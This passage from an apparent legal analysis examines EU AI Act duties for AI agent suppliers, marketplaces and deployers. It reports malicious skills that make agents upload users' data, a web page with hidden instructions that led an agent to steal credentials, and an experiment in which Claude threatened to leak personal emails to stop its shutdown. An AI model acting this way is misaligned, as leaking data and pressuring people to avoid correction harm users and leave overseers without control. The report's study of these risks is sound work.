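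The protected material may include source code, internal documents and a model's parameters. The retailer can do without most of these and is more likely to need performance figures, which suppliers may also regard as commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party.

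A third party could, for example, examine the developer's bias tests and tell the retailer whether they were adequate. The retailer and its suppliers could arrange this by contract. Sending the material only to an authority is legally harder, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the provider. Schnurr thinks official guidance could specify when disclosure to an authority would be enough.

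Suppliers should not be able to use paragraph 5 as a general excuse for refusing to cooperate. The legislators expressly required them to disclose known limitations and failure modes, and that requirement would mean little if a supplier could call every fault a trade secret. The supplier can explain that the assistant tends to favour the first few CVs in a batch without revealing the code that causes it.

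### Is an exclusion clause fair?

The supplier has a strong case for excluding high-risk uses. It designed and priced an office assistant and may have no expertise in recruitment. Without the exception, a customer paying a small monthly fee could ignore the assistant's stated purpose and demand documents, test access and staff time. Schnurr warns that broad requests from many customers could overwhelm suppliers and delay their answers to legitimate requests. Uncertain or excessive duties could also make suppliers withdraw from fields such as medicine, where AI could be especially useful.

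The customer can also learn from the exclusion that it needs a different product for hiring. A retailer that reads the exclusion before connecting the applications mailbox can easily comply by not using the assistant for hiring or by buying a system whose supplier has assessed it for that purpose.

A retailer that goes ahead anyway becomes responsible for things it cannot do alone, such as checking the training data. The exclusion effectively bans the use, because the retailer has no realistic way to comply. That is fair to a company that deliberately broke a clear rule. It works less well when employees gradually start using the agent to compare candidates, or the agent starts selecting them unprompted, because nobody consulted the terms before the use began. An employer that discovers this should stop the use, but it may still need the supplier's logs to find out which applicants the assistant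 rejected.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of Schnurr's two papers, recommends that responsibility follow the companies best placed to manage the risk. By that standard, the exception is too broad. It is reasonable to excuse a supplier from preparing documentation and arranging test access for a use it prohibited, but much less reasonable to excuse it from disclosing known faults and model changes. The supplier already has this information and could publish most of it once for all its customers, sharing security weaknesses through a confidential channel. The retailer has no other reliable way to learn about model changes.

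## What must a marketplace that lists agents do?

The marketplace where the retailer bought its office assistant knows who else bought it and could warn them all about a fault or a new model. It must do so only in certain cases, mostly involving sales to private users. Those sales bring duties under the General Product Safety Regulation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. The AI Act has no separate role for marketplaces, and its duties for distributors cover only high-risk systems.

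### Where people get agents and add-ons

Phone app stores list finished agents for private users, and cloud marketplaces list them for businesses. In July 2025, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, added a category for other companies' agents and tools to its marketplace (AWS, 2025). That November, AWS counted more than 30,000 listings of all kinds. It also introduced an "agent mode", in which buyers describe what they need, upload their requirements and receive suggestions (AWS, 2025).

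Sellers largely decide how to describe their products. In a guide, AWS tells them to tag existing agents so that the agents appear in the new category. In June 2026, AWS launched an AI tool that drafts listings from a seller's website, documents and case studies, and checks them (AWS, 2026). The tool could affect a supplier's duties, because sales material helps define an agent's intended purpose under the AI Act. If it draws on an old case study about recruitment, the supplier could advertise a high-risk use without meaning to.

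Some AI companies run stores for additions to their own agents. OpenAI, for example, has a directory of plugins for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A plugin contains a connection to outside software, a set of written instructions called a skill, or both. ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026).

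OpenAI reviews plugins before it lists them. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, publishers must verify their identity, and OpenAI may scan a plugin or review it manually. For plugins that connect to outside software, OpenAI also asks for five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should not act, and a video of the tests (*Upload and submit your plugin*).

After publication, OpenAI scans the connected software every day. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. But OpenAI keeps only a copy of each tool's description. The software runs on the publisher's servers, so the publisher can change what a tool does before any scan detects the change.

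Public registries of skills are much larger and less selective. A skill is usually a folder of instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts that an agent can run with its own permissions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. ClawHub runs three scanners on its skills, and another registry, skills.sh, uses three others. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP.

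### Malicious skills on ClawHub

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, February 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Koi had found a coordinated attack on the ClawHub registry. *SkillSieve* (2026) reports that an audit of 2,857 skills found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign, ClawHavoc.

A skill can be malicious without containing harmful code. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step instructs the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The agent does so and leaks the data.

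After the first reports, ClawHub began scanning skills automatically and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May 2026. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

A larger study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity, and the platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Registries can act on reports, but correctly identifying malicious skills is harder. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious, considered 34 harmless and put the remaining 28 in between.

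Scanners do even worse. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious varies widely between marketplaces, from 46.8% on ClawHub to 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The best registry scanner that Yang and colleagues tested missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If a registry ran it on the 98,380 skills, and only the 157 were malicious, it would catch about 149 of them and wrongly flag about 17,500 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged skills would be malicious. The error rates come from selected test sets, so the result on a real registry could differ, but a registry that automatically deleted every flagged skill would mostly delete harmless ones.

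### Is a marketplace a distributor under the AI Act?

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge.

A marketplace supplies an agent if it buys and resells licences, but not if it only sends buyers to the supplier's website. An app store that delivers the program under a contract between the buyer and the supplier is harder to classify. "Supply" is broad enough to cover delivery, and the definition of a distributor does not require it to own the product. But if delivery alone were enough, an ordinary web host could be a distributor too. A better test would be whether the marketplace controls the transaction, for example by approving the product,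 setting the terms of sale and delivering it. Under that test, many app stores would be distributors.

A skill registry probably would not, because a folder of instructions cannot generate output without an agent and so is hardly an AI system.

The EU AI Act's *Article 24* sets out the duties of distributors of high-risk systems. These duties begin when the other high-risk rules do. Before supplying such a system, a distributor must check that:

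- it has a CE marking, by which the provider indicates that it meets the EU requirements;
- it comes with the EU declaration of conformity and instructions; and
- the provider has given its contact details and has a quality management system, and any importer has given its own contact details.

The distributor does not have to test the system, but it must not supply the system if it has information that gives it reason to think the system does not comply. If it has already supplied the system, it must fix, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that another responsible company does. If the system also presents a risk, the distributor must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities.

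These checks would not have stopped the retailer, because the office assistant was probably not high-risk when the marketplace sold it. They should catch a supplier that advertises an agent for shortlisting job applicants but has not put a CE marking on it.

A marketplace can also be an importer if it is based in the EU and is the first to supply a system there under the name of a non-EU company. A German reseller of an American agent could qualify, but a website that only lists the agent would not. An importer must check more than a distributor does, including that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment.

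### Duties when private users can buy

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, an online marketplace is an intermediary service that lets consumers conclude distance contracts with traders for the sale of products. A cloud marketplace that accepts only business customers is outside this definition. A registry where hobbyists share skills for free is also outside it, because the hobbyists are not traders and do not sell anything.

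It is less clear whether a monthly subscription to an agent is a "sale". The Commission's view that chatbots are products suggests that a subscription should count as one, since the marketplace rules would otherwise not cover many chatbots. In the example, the rules probably apply to the office assistant's listing if private users can buy it on the marketplace, even though the retailer bought it as a business.

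Article 22 of the regulation requires an online marketplace to:

- register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and name contact points for authorities and consumers;
- comply within two working days when an authority orders it to remove or block a listing for a dangerous product, or to add a warning;
- process reports about unsafe products within three working days;
- let suppliers display the manufacturer's contact details, product identification and safety warnings, and commit to offering only compliant products;
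- suspend suppliers that frequently offer non-compliant products, after warning them; and
- notify affected buyers directly of recalls it knows about, and report dangerous products and serious accidents to the authorities.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, small companies do not have to suspend suppliers or design their listings around safety information, unless the EU has designated them as very large platforms. The guidelines also extend the marketplace duties to products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

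Under the European Union's regulation, an authority can order a marketplace to remove every identical listing for a dangerous product, but the order cannot require the marketplace to assess the listings independently. A publisher might therefore avoid removal by renaming a skill and rewriting a few lines. A more basic limit is the regulation's focus on health and safety, under which a skill that steals passwords rarely counts as a dangerous product.

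### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act covers illegal content of any kind, so it can apply to a password-stealing skill. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content its users store if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the service also loses this protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

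Every hosting service must let people report illegal content. A report gives the service knowledge of that content if a careful operator could tell from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. Unit 42's reports about the five skills would probably meet that standard, but a complaint that the office assistant might be used for hiring would not, because the listing is lawful.

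Article 8 prevents EU countries from imposing a general duty on a marketplace to monitor its listings or look for illegal activity. A marketplace can still scan voluntarily, and under Article 7 it does not lose the exemption merely for scanning in good faith. But the results could give it knowledge of illegal content. Yang and colleagues found that one of ClawHub's scanners reports high-risk problems in 50.4% of skills, so a warning from that scanner is weak evidence of one. If an employee examines the skill and confirms the problem, the marketplace knows about it.

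The Act adds duties for marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, again with an exception for small companies. Before a trader can sell there, the marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade register number, and make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. It must also make reasonable efforts to check random listings against official databases of illegal products and services. If it learns that a trader sold something illegal, it must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months. Unlike the general product safety rules, these duties clearly cover services, so they apply whether or not an agent in a browser is a product.

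The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules unchanged. A marketplace that counts as a distributor therefore must make the Article 24 checks on the high-risk systems it supplies, but has no general duty to investigate all its listings. According to Recital 118, the AI Act adds to the duties of intermediaries that build AI into their own services, which could include a marketplace with an AI search assistant.

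### When the marketplace does more than list

Like a reseller, a marketplace can have different roles for different listings.

| What the marketplace does | Role under the AI Act | Role under the General Product Safety Regulation | Does the hosting exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the agent under its own name | Provider | Manufacturer | Not to its own agent |
| Resells the agent under the supplier's name | Distributor or importer | Distributor or importer | Not to its own sales |
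| Takes payment on the supplier's behalf | No change from this alone | Still an online marketplace, if consumers can buy | Yes, if its role otherwise remains neutral |
| Runs the supplier's agent on its own servers | Possibly distributor | Unclear | To stored content, but less clearly to what the agent does |
| Combines the agent with its own model | Provider of the model, and of the whole system if it sells it under its own name | Manufacturer, if it sells the combination under its own name | Not to its own model |

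The AI Act treats free and paid supply alike, so whether users pay for an agent matters less than how the marketplace presents the sale. Under the Digital Services Act, a marketplace can lose its exemption from liability under consumer protection law if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself was selling the agent.

A marketplace may also run the agents it lists. AWS (2025), for example, offers usage-based and contract pricing for agents compatible with AgentCore Runtime, its service for running agents. A company that runs an agent may have the agent's logs and be able to stop it for every customer at once. The General Product Safety Regulation places duties on companies that store and dispatch other companies' goods, but has no equivalent role for companies that run other companies' software.

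OpenAI is more than an intermediary for its plugin directory, because it also makes the agent that uses the plugins. If a private user adds a health plugin to ChatGPT, OpenAI's model still reads the data and writes the advice. Manufacturers must consider what people will foreseeably connect to their products, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a plugin it had approved.

### Useful measures and legal duties

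Marketplaces already take some measures that the law does not require, while the law requires others only for certain listings or customers.

| Measure | Current example | When EU law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the supplier's identity | OpenAI verifies individuals and businesses | When traders sell to consumers, unless the marketplace is small |
| Scan listings | ClawHub, skills.sh and OpenAI use automated scans | No general duty, but larger consumer marketplaces must make random checks against official databases |
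| Require test evidence | OpenAI asks for eight test cases for plugins that connect to outside software | No general duty, but distributors must check the conformity documents of high-risk systems |
| Notify users | AWS, OpenAI and the registries could contact customers with accounts | For recalls, safety warnings and illegal sales, mainly to consumers |
| Withdraw a listing | OpenClaw deleted the five skills that Unit 42 reported | When an authority orders it, or when a distributor finds that a high-risk system does not comply |

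A marketplace that ignores a convincing report of an illegal listing also risks losing the hosting exemption. The Product Liability Directive has separate rules on when a platform must compensate people for harm from a defective product.

The retailer benefits little from the notification duties because it is a business. Under the Commission's guidelines, sellers and marketplaces may also inform business customers about recalls, but they do not have to. None of these laws requires a marketplace to tell customers that an agent has a new model, unless the change leads to a recall or a safety warning.

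### Are marketplaces the best point of control?

The ClawHub case supports giving marketplaces more responsibility. One campaign accounted for nearly all the malicious skills in the February audit, and a marketplace can ban an account and remove its skills faster than thousands of users can check them. Identity checks would make it harder for a banned publisher to return under another name. A marketplace also hosts many suppliers' products, so it can notice when several listings contain the same hidden instruction.

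But a marketplace examines a listing before it knows how most buyers will use the agent. The office assistant could pass an identity check, a malware scan and all of OpenAI's test cases, and the retailer could still connect it to the applications mailbox the next day. Even for a single skill, Yang and colleagues found that scanners often raise false alarms because they don't account for its purpose. For example, a scanner may flag a backup tool for reading passwords it needs to make the backup. Judging whether an agent is suitable for use in hiring at a particular company takes much more information than judging a single skill.

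Publishers can also bypass the marketplace. OpenAI does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks (code that runs automatically at set points) in its public directory, but tells publishers that users can install them manually in Codex. Stricter review could push more of the risky software outside the directory, but it would still protect people who rely on the directory.

Marketplaces are well placed to identify suppliers, remove malicious listings and pass on warnings, and the law could reasonably require larger ones to do these things for business customers too. The company that chose an agent's new use should remain responsible for testing the agent in that use.

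There is an exception when the buyer tells the marketplace what it wants the agent for. If a company uses AWS's agent mode to look for software that ranks job applicants, the marketplace could leave out agents whose suppliers exclude use in hiring, or warn the buyer about them. This check would be easy and useful, but it would not have flagged the retailer's purchase, because the retailer bought its assistant for office work.

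## How far must a developer plan for misuse?

Few customers tell a supplier what they will do with its agent, so the supplier has to anticipate their uses. EU product law makes manufacturers responsible for some uses that their instructions forbid. A furniture maker can label a chair "do not stand on this chair", but people will still stand on it to change a light bulb, and the maker has to design the chair with that in mind.

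### How product law defines foreseeable misuse

The EU's first machinery directive, from 1989, required manufacturers to consider the uses they could reasonably expect as well as normal use. A 2006 directive defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour, and the Machinery Regulation keeps that definition. The Blue Guide uses similar wording for products in general, but the behaviour must also be lawful. For instance, a maker of professional power tools has to expect that some amateurs will use them.

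Article 3(13) of the AI Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, covers use outside a system's intended purpose when it stems from human behaviour that one could reasonably foresee, or from the system's contact with other systems, whether or not those use AI. The older formulas do not mention other systems. The addition suits agents because they constantly exchange data with other software, which can lead to misuse that nobody decided on. For example, if the office assistant shares calendar entries with a staff-planning program, and that program starts using them to score employees' punctuality, the assistant is helping to evaluate workers, which its supplier never intended.

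| Source | What misuse departs from | What the maker must expect |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | No separate definition of misuse | Normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use |
| Blue Guide | The intended use | Lawful and readily predictable human behaviour |
| Machinery Regulation | The instructions | Readily predictable human behaviour |
| AI Act | The intended purpose | Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems |

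The AI Act also leaves out the word "lawful", which matters for criminal use. Its definition is partly circular, because it defines foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. "Readily predictable" is a little more helpful, since it suggests behaviour that a maker would think of without much research.

### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act turn this definition into duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Article 13 requires the instructions to warn deployers about known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks. Article 14 requires human oversight that can prevent or limit harm, including harm from misuse.

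A vendor that sells a system for ranking applicants for shop jobs can predict that some managers will reject people based on the score alone, and that some customers will use the system to decide which existing employees to dismiss. Under Article 9, the vendor might block the system from reading current employees' records. Under Article 13, it would explain that the scores do not measure how well existing employees do their jobs. Under Article 14, it might hide each score until the manager has opened the application.

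Article 9 limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider does not have to solve problems that only its customer can solve, such as a manager who discriminates even after reading every application.

More importantly, all three articles apply only to high-risk systems. The supplier of an ordinary office assistant has no duty under them to plan for its use in hiring, even if that use was easy to predict.

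### Foreseen and foreseeable changes

The rules on substantial modification also refer to foresight, but they depend on whether the first maker actually foresaw a change when it made its assessment, while the misuse rules depend on whether it should have foreseen the use.

If the hiring vendor assessed its system for use in dismissals and built in suitable limits, it remains responsible when a customer uses it for that purpose. If a customer introduces a use that nobody could reasonably have predicted, such as ranking tenants for a block of flats, the customer is responsible.

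Responsibility is shared when a use was foreseeable but the vendor never assessed it. A customer that adapts the system for dismissals has made a change not foreseen in the initial assessment, so the customer can become the provider of the modified system. But the vendor has also failed in its duty under Article 9 to consider this misuse before selling the system. That duty matters even when responsibility passes to someone else, because without it a vendor could shift work onto its customers simply by writing a short risk assessment.

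The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25 has no foreseeability test. A company that puts an ordinary agent to a high-risk use becomes its provider even if the original supplier foresaw that use, and the supplier then has at most a duty to cooperate. As a result, the AI Act gives original suppliers the least responsibility for foreseeable misuse of general-purpose agents, where such misuse is most likely. Foreseeable use also matters in compensation claims, which follow separate rules.

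### Could the supplier have foreseen the hiring tool?

The supplier of the office assistant could easily have predicted that a customer would use it to rank job applicants. Applications are documents that arrive by email, and the supplier advertises help with documents and email. A customer with 300 applications and one afternoon to read them will probably ask the assistant for the best ten. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among the most common categories of agents, and say such agents screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. The office assistant already has the connections for this work, except a link to specialist recruitment software.

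The retailer becomes the provider when the high-risk rules start, and then has to plan for misuse of its own hiring tool. A district manager might use the tool to choose staff for redundancy, or the payroll system might use the tool's rankings to set starting salaries. The retailer controls the assistant's permissions, so it can prevent both by denying the assistant access to staff files and blocking its connection to payroll.

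The result is different if a private user buys the same assistant and asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. That use is just as predictable, and a wrong answer could injure someone. If the General Product Safety Regulation covers the assistant, as the Commission's view of software suggests, the supplier must make it safe for that use. EU law can therefore require the supplier to plan for questions about medicines but not for use in hiring. This is because the regulation protects health and safety, while the AI Act's misuse rules protect only people affected by high-risk systems.

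### Is every use of an agent foreseeable?

The concept of foreseeable misuse depends on some uses being unforeseeable. A drill has few plausible uses, but a capable agent can attempt almost anything that involves text, and its supplier knows this. If every use is foreseeable, a supplier cannot assess them all, and may respond with a long list of warnings that few people will read.

A supplier can make planning for misuse manageable by assessing the agent's possible actions instead of every reason someone might have for taking them. Nannini and colleagues say a provider's basic task is to list exhaustively the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The office assistant has perhaps a few dozen actions, such as sending a message, deleting a file or sharing a calendar. The supplier can ask how each action could cause harm and set limits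 on it, whether the customer is a florist or a bank. A draft European standard on risk management under Article 9 supports this approach, since it requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness.

This works well for harm that comes from actions. A rule that a person must approve every payment protects both the florist and the bank. It works less well for harm that depends on context. For example, ranking documents by relevance is harmless for invoices but high-risk for job applications. For such uses, the supplier also has to know which fields are sensitive, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a starting point. The supplier can reasonably plan for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking without imagining every possible customer.

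Foreseeability is therefore a workable test for agents if authorities apply it to kinds of action and to well-known sensitive uses. They should not treat a misuse as foreseeable just because the underlying model is capable of it.

### Narrowing the purpose on paper

The AI Act defines misuse as use that departs from the purpose the provider describes. A provider can therefore turn an intended use into a misuse by narrowing that description, even if the software and its customers stay the same.

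Excluding a use makes a limited difference if the system remains high-risk, because the provider must still plan for foreseeable misuse. But if the supplier of a general-purpose agent excludes every high-risk use, the agent is not high-risk, so Articles 9, 13 and 14 do not apply. The supplier then has no duty under those articles to plan for customers who ignore the exclusion, even if it expects thousands of them to do so.

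The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address how far a developer must plan for misuse. Under them, an agent marketed for a broad range of uses can be classed as high-risk. If a supplier's terms forbid using the agent for hiring but its video demonstrates that use, the ban would not keep the agent from being classed as high-risk.

The draft guidelines focus on how the provider presents the system. They do not specify what follows if the provider's materials are consistent but customers ignore them, for example if its own usage records show that a fifth of its customers use the system to rank applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated intent to how people actually use an agent, though they think the draft helps. The final guidelines could address this. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that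 the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

A supplier's knowledge of actual use should count. If it learns that its agent is widely used for hiring and does nothing to stop this, it can hardly claim that its exclusion of that use is genuine. It has a much better claim if it warns those customers or blocks the function.

The draft also makes responsibility depend too heavily on marketing. Two suppliers could sell nearly identical assistants, one marketed for "any business task" and the other for mail and calendars. Only the first would have to meet the high-risk requirements. A modest duty on both suppliers to plan for foreseeable misuse would be more proportionate.

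### When the agent chooses the harmful step

An agent can also cause harm when its user asks for something ordinary. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider this a basic flaw in the AI Act. An agent works out its own route to a goal, and the route can vary from one run to the next. They conclude that the original developer cannot foresee any of the intermediate steps.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. Although no user had misused it, the agent threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless the leaders cancelled the shutdown.

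The AI Act's definition of misuse fits this case badly, because the harmful step resulted neither from human behaviour outside the intended purpose nor from another system. A provider of a high-risk system still has to address the risk, because Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks during intended use and Article 15 requires the system to be accurate and robust. An agent that causes harm without being instructed to is better understood as defective than as misused.

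Osmond and Jego go too far in saying that the steps are unforeseeable, at least for legal purposes. A developer can predict that an agent may send a harmful message without predicting which one. Their own discussion of data protection supports this. If an agent reads personal data that it does not need, they blame the developer for failing to restrict its access, and they argue that an agent's instructions and tools set the limits of what it can do. If so, a developer that chooses those tools can foresee the kinds of harm they make possible.

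This reply is weaker when harm builds up gradually or arises between several systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research finding that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense, though each was being used for its intended purpose of setting prices. Article 9 might cover such a risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt it deals adequately with harm that providers did not anticipate and that emerges only from real interactions. A provider can set a maximum price in advance, but it cannot easily test its system against every competitor's.

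### Deliberate crime

Traditional product safety law is designed for people who are careless, hurried or inexperienced. A machine guard protects a tired worker, and a warning label helps someone who does not know the danger. Neither does much to stop a person who intends harm, and the Blue Guide's reference to lawful behaviour suggests that manufacturers need not plan for criminals.

That limit is hard to defend for agents, because their criminal use is easy to predict. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state reportedly used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage. Criminals can also hijack someone else's agent. In another case Gardhouse and colleagues describe, hidden instructions on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

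The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse can cover both careless and criminal use, since it does not require the foreseeable behaviour to be lawful. But foreseeability does not determine how strong the safeguards must be. Unlike a careless user, a criminal will try several ways around a safeguard. The instructions that Article 13 requires can even help people misuse the system if they describe a misuse in enough detail to copy.

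Other provisions of the Act handle crime better. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output, which would cover an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. Model developers have the most demanding duties, under the safety chapter of the code of practice. They should plan even for severe harm that is unlikely, and can reduce the risk by delaying a release or restricting access.

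Gardhouse and colleagues think model developers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, and they are generally right about dangerous capabilities. But a model developer sees less of what happens inside an agent than the agent's supplier does. Many safeguards are designed to detect a single harmful request, while a criminal can divide a fraud into steps that each look innocent. In an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, a hijacked personal advice agent gives helpful answers in each conversation while slowly steering the user's decisions. The supplier is better placed to notice that pattern because it can see the whole sequence of actions. If its agent is not high-risk, however, none of the AI Act's general misuse rules requires it to look for such patterns.

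### When new misuses appear after release

The list of foreseeable misuses grows once people start using a product. Anthropic's vending machine experiment shows how quickly this can happen. Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Gardhouse and colleagues think the researchers could not have anticipated the methods customers used.

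After that trial, anyone running a similar agent could expect customers to haggle with it. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic's experience in its own offices had not prepared the agent for the newspaper's, and repurposing an agent changes its situation much more than moving it to a new office does.

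The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are good on paper. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process, regularly reviewed and updated throughout a system's life. A provider therefore cannot rely only on what it knew on the day of release. The monitoring rules govern how it must collect information about actual use.

However, later knowledge does not change who became responsible earlier. The test is whether the vendor foresaw the misuse in the initial conformity assessment. If the vendor adds the misuse to its risk file in the second year, a customer that had already become a provider by repurposing the agent in that way remains one. This is reasonable, because otherwise a customer's legal role could change whenever the vendor edited a document.

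The office assistant's supplier has no duty under Article 9 to review misuse. If the model developer installs a model that is much better at comparing long documents, every customer will be more tempted to use the assistant to rank applicants. The supplier may leave its sales pages unchanged, and the AI Act does not clearly require it to reconsider them.

### A ban with its own standard of care

In July 2026, the EU took a different approach to one kind of misuse when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*,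 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum for breaching the high-risk rules.

The prohibitions cover more than apps designed to undress people in photographs. Under the European Union's amended text, a provider may not put a system on the market if:

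- producing such material is its intended purpose; or
- its design or capabilities make this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The safeguards must reliably prevent the system from producing the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. The rule applies to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. If the office assistant can edit images, its supplier must prevent an employee from using it to make a colleague appear undressed in a holiday photograph, even though no sales page mentions pictures.

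The European Union's explanatory recitals list possible measures, including cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and letting people report it. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing the material, or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. They must also account for predictable ways around them. If someone gets past them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. A provider can do more if it runs the system on a website than if it has published the system for download.

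The recitals do not divide this work between the model developer and the agent supplier. The office assistant's supplier is responsible for the system, but usually only the developer can clean the training data or train the model to refuse. The supplier can filter images, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. It should also test the developer's safeguards itself, because it is the supplier that breaches the prohibition if the system as a whole is inadequate.

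A deployer breaches the prohibition only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing the banned material. A company that bypasses a lawful system's safeguards to do this is in breach, but not one that produces such an image by accident. Private users are not deployers under the AI Act, so the ban on use does not apply to someone who makes these images for personal reasons. Criminal law may apply, but the AI Act's protection against private users depends entirely on the provider's safeguards.

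These prohibitions avoid several weaknesses of a general foreseeability standard. The supplier cannot argue that nobody expected the misuse, because the law names it. Nor can it rely on a clause in its terms, because the text requires technical measures. The prohibitions clearly cover deliberate misuse, and the supplier must keep correcting reported misuse after release. Authorities can also test the "reproducible" criterion by repeatedly entering the same kinds of request and seeing how often the safeguards fail.

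The limit on technical modification also helps to divide responsibility. The original provider is responsible if a user can get a banned image with just a cleverly worded request. But if another company retrains the system to remove its safeguards and then releases it, that company has made the banned outcome possible. The amended Act does not define a significant technical modification. A little fine-tuning can undo safeguards, so it matters whether "significant" refers to the work a change requires or to its effect. It makes more sense to ask how much skill and effort the change requires, because a test based on effect would excuse the provider whenever a change defeated the safeguards.

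The Commission may clarify this in its guidelines on the prohibitions. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until the final version appears, providers have to decide for themselves what is reasonable and adequate, and they risk the Act's highest fines if they judge wrongly.

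### Would it help to name more misuses?

Naming a misuse works best when the result is easy to recognise and has few legitimate uses. Child sexual abuse material meets both conditions almost completely. Intimate images of adults are harder, because the same picture is lawful if the person agreed to it. Under the European Union's recitals, systems intended to produce such images should therefore have a way to collect and demonstrate consent.

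Many agent misuses depend much more on context, so a filter cannot identify the harm from the output alone. A ranked list of applicants looks the same whether or not the employer has properly assessed the tool, and a payment to a criminal looks much like a payment to a new supplier.

Legislators also tend to name misuses only after they have become common. The prohibitions on these images took effect more than two years after the AI Act entered into force, when the systems were already widespread. To add another prohibition, the EU would have to amend the Act again. If suppliers had to plan only for named misuses, they could ignore a new and obvious danger until legislators named it.

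General foreseeability should therefore remain, and should apply in a lighter form to agents that are not high-risk. But for a few common and serious misuses, the structure of the new prohibitions would work better, even where an outright ban would be wrong. For hiring, for example, an authority could test an office assistant by giving it twenty CVs and asking for the best five. If the assistant ranked them, the law could require its supplier to have added a reasonable safeguard, such as a pause until an administrator confirms that the company has assessed the assistant for hiring.

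Some employees would reword their requests to avoid the check, and the assistant would sometimes interrupt harmless work. The supplier can meet a standard of reasonable care despite both problems. The safeguard would cost the supplier far less than a conformity assessment, and it would have alerted the retailer before the assistant ranked the first applicant.

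## Do safety tests remain valid after an agent is changed, and who must repeat them?

A safety test records how an agent behaved with a particular model, instructions, tools and permissions. If a company changes any of these, the result may no longer apply. The supplier may have checked that the office assistant drafts polite and correct replies, but that is little evidence of how the assistant will rank job applicants.

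Many safety tests check whether an agent is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. A capable agent can still be misaligned. For example, if the retailer asks its assistant to fill vacancies quickly, the assistant might read managers' private messages to find out what kind of applicant they like. The managers may be happy with the people it suggests, but the retailer never meant it to read those messages.

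### The nearest legal duties to alignment

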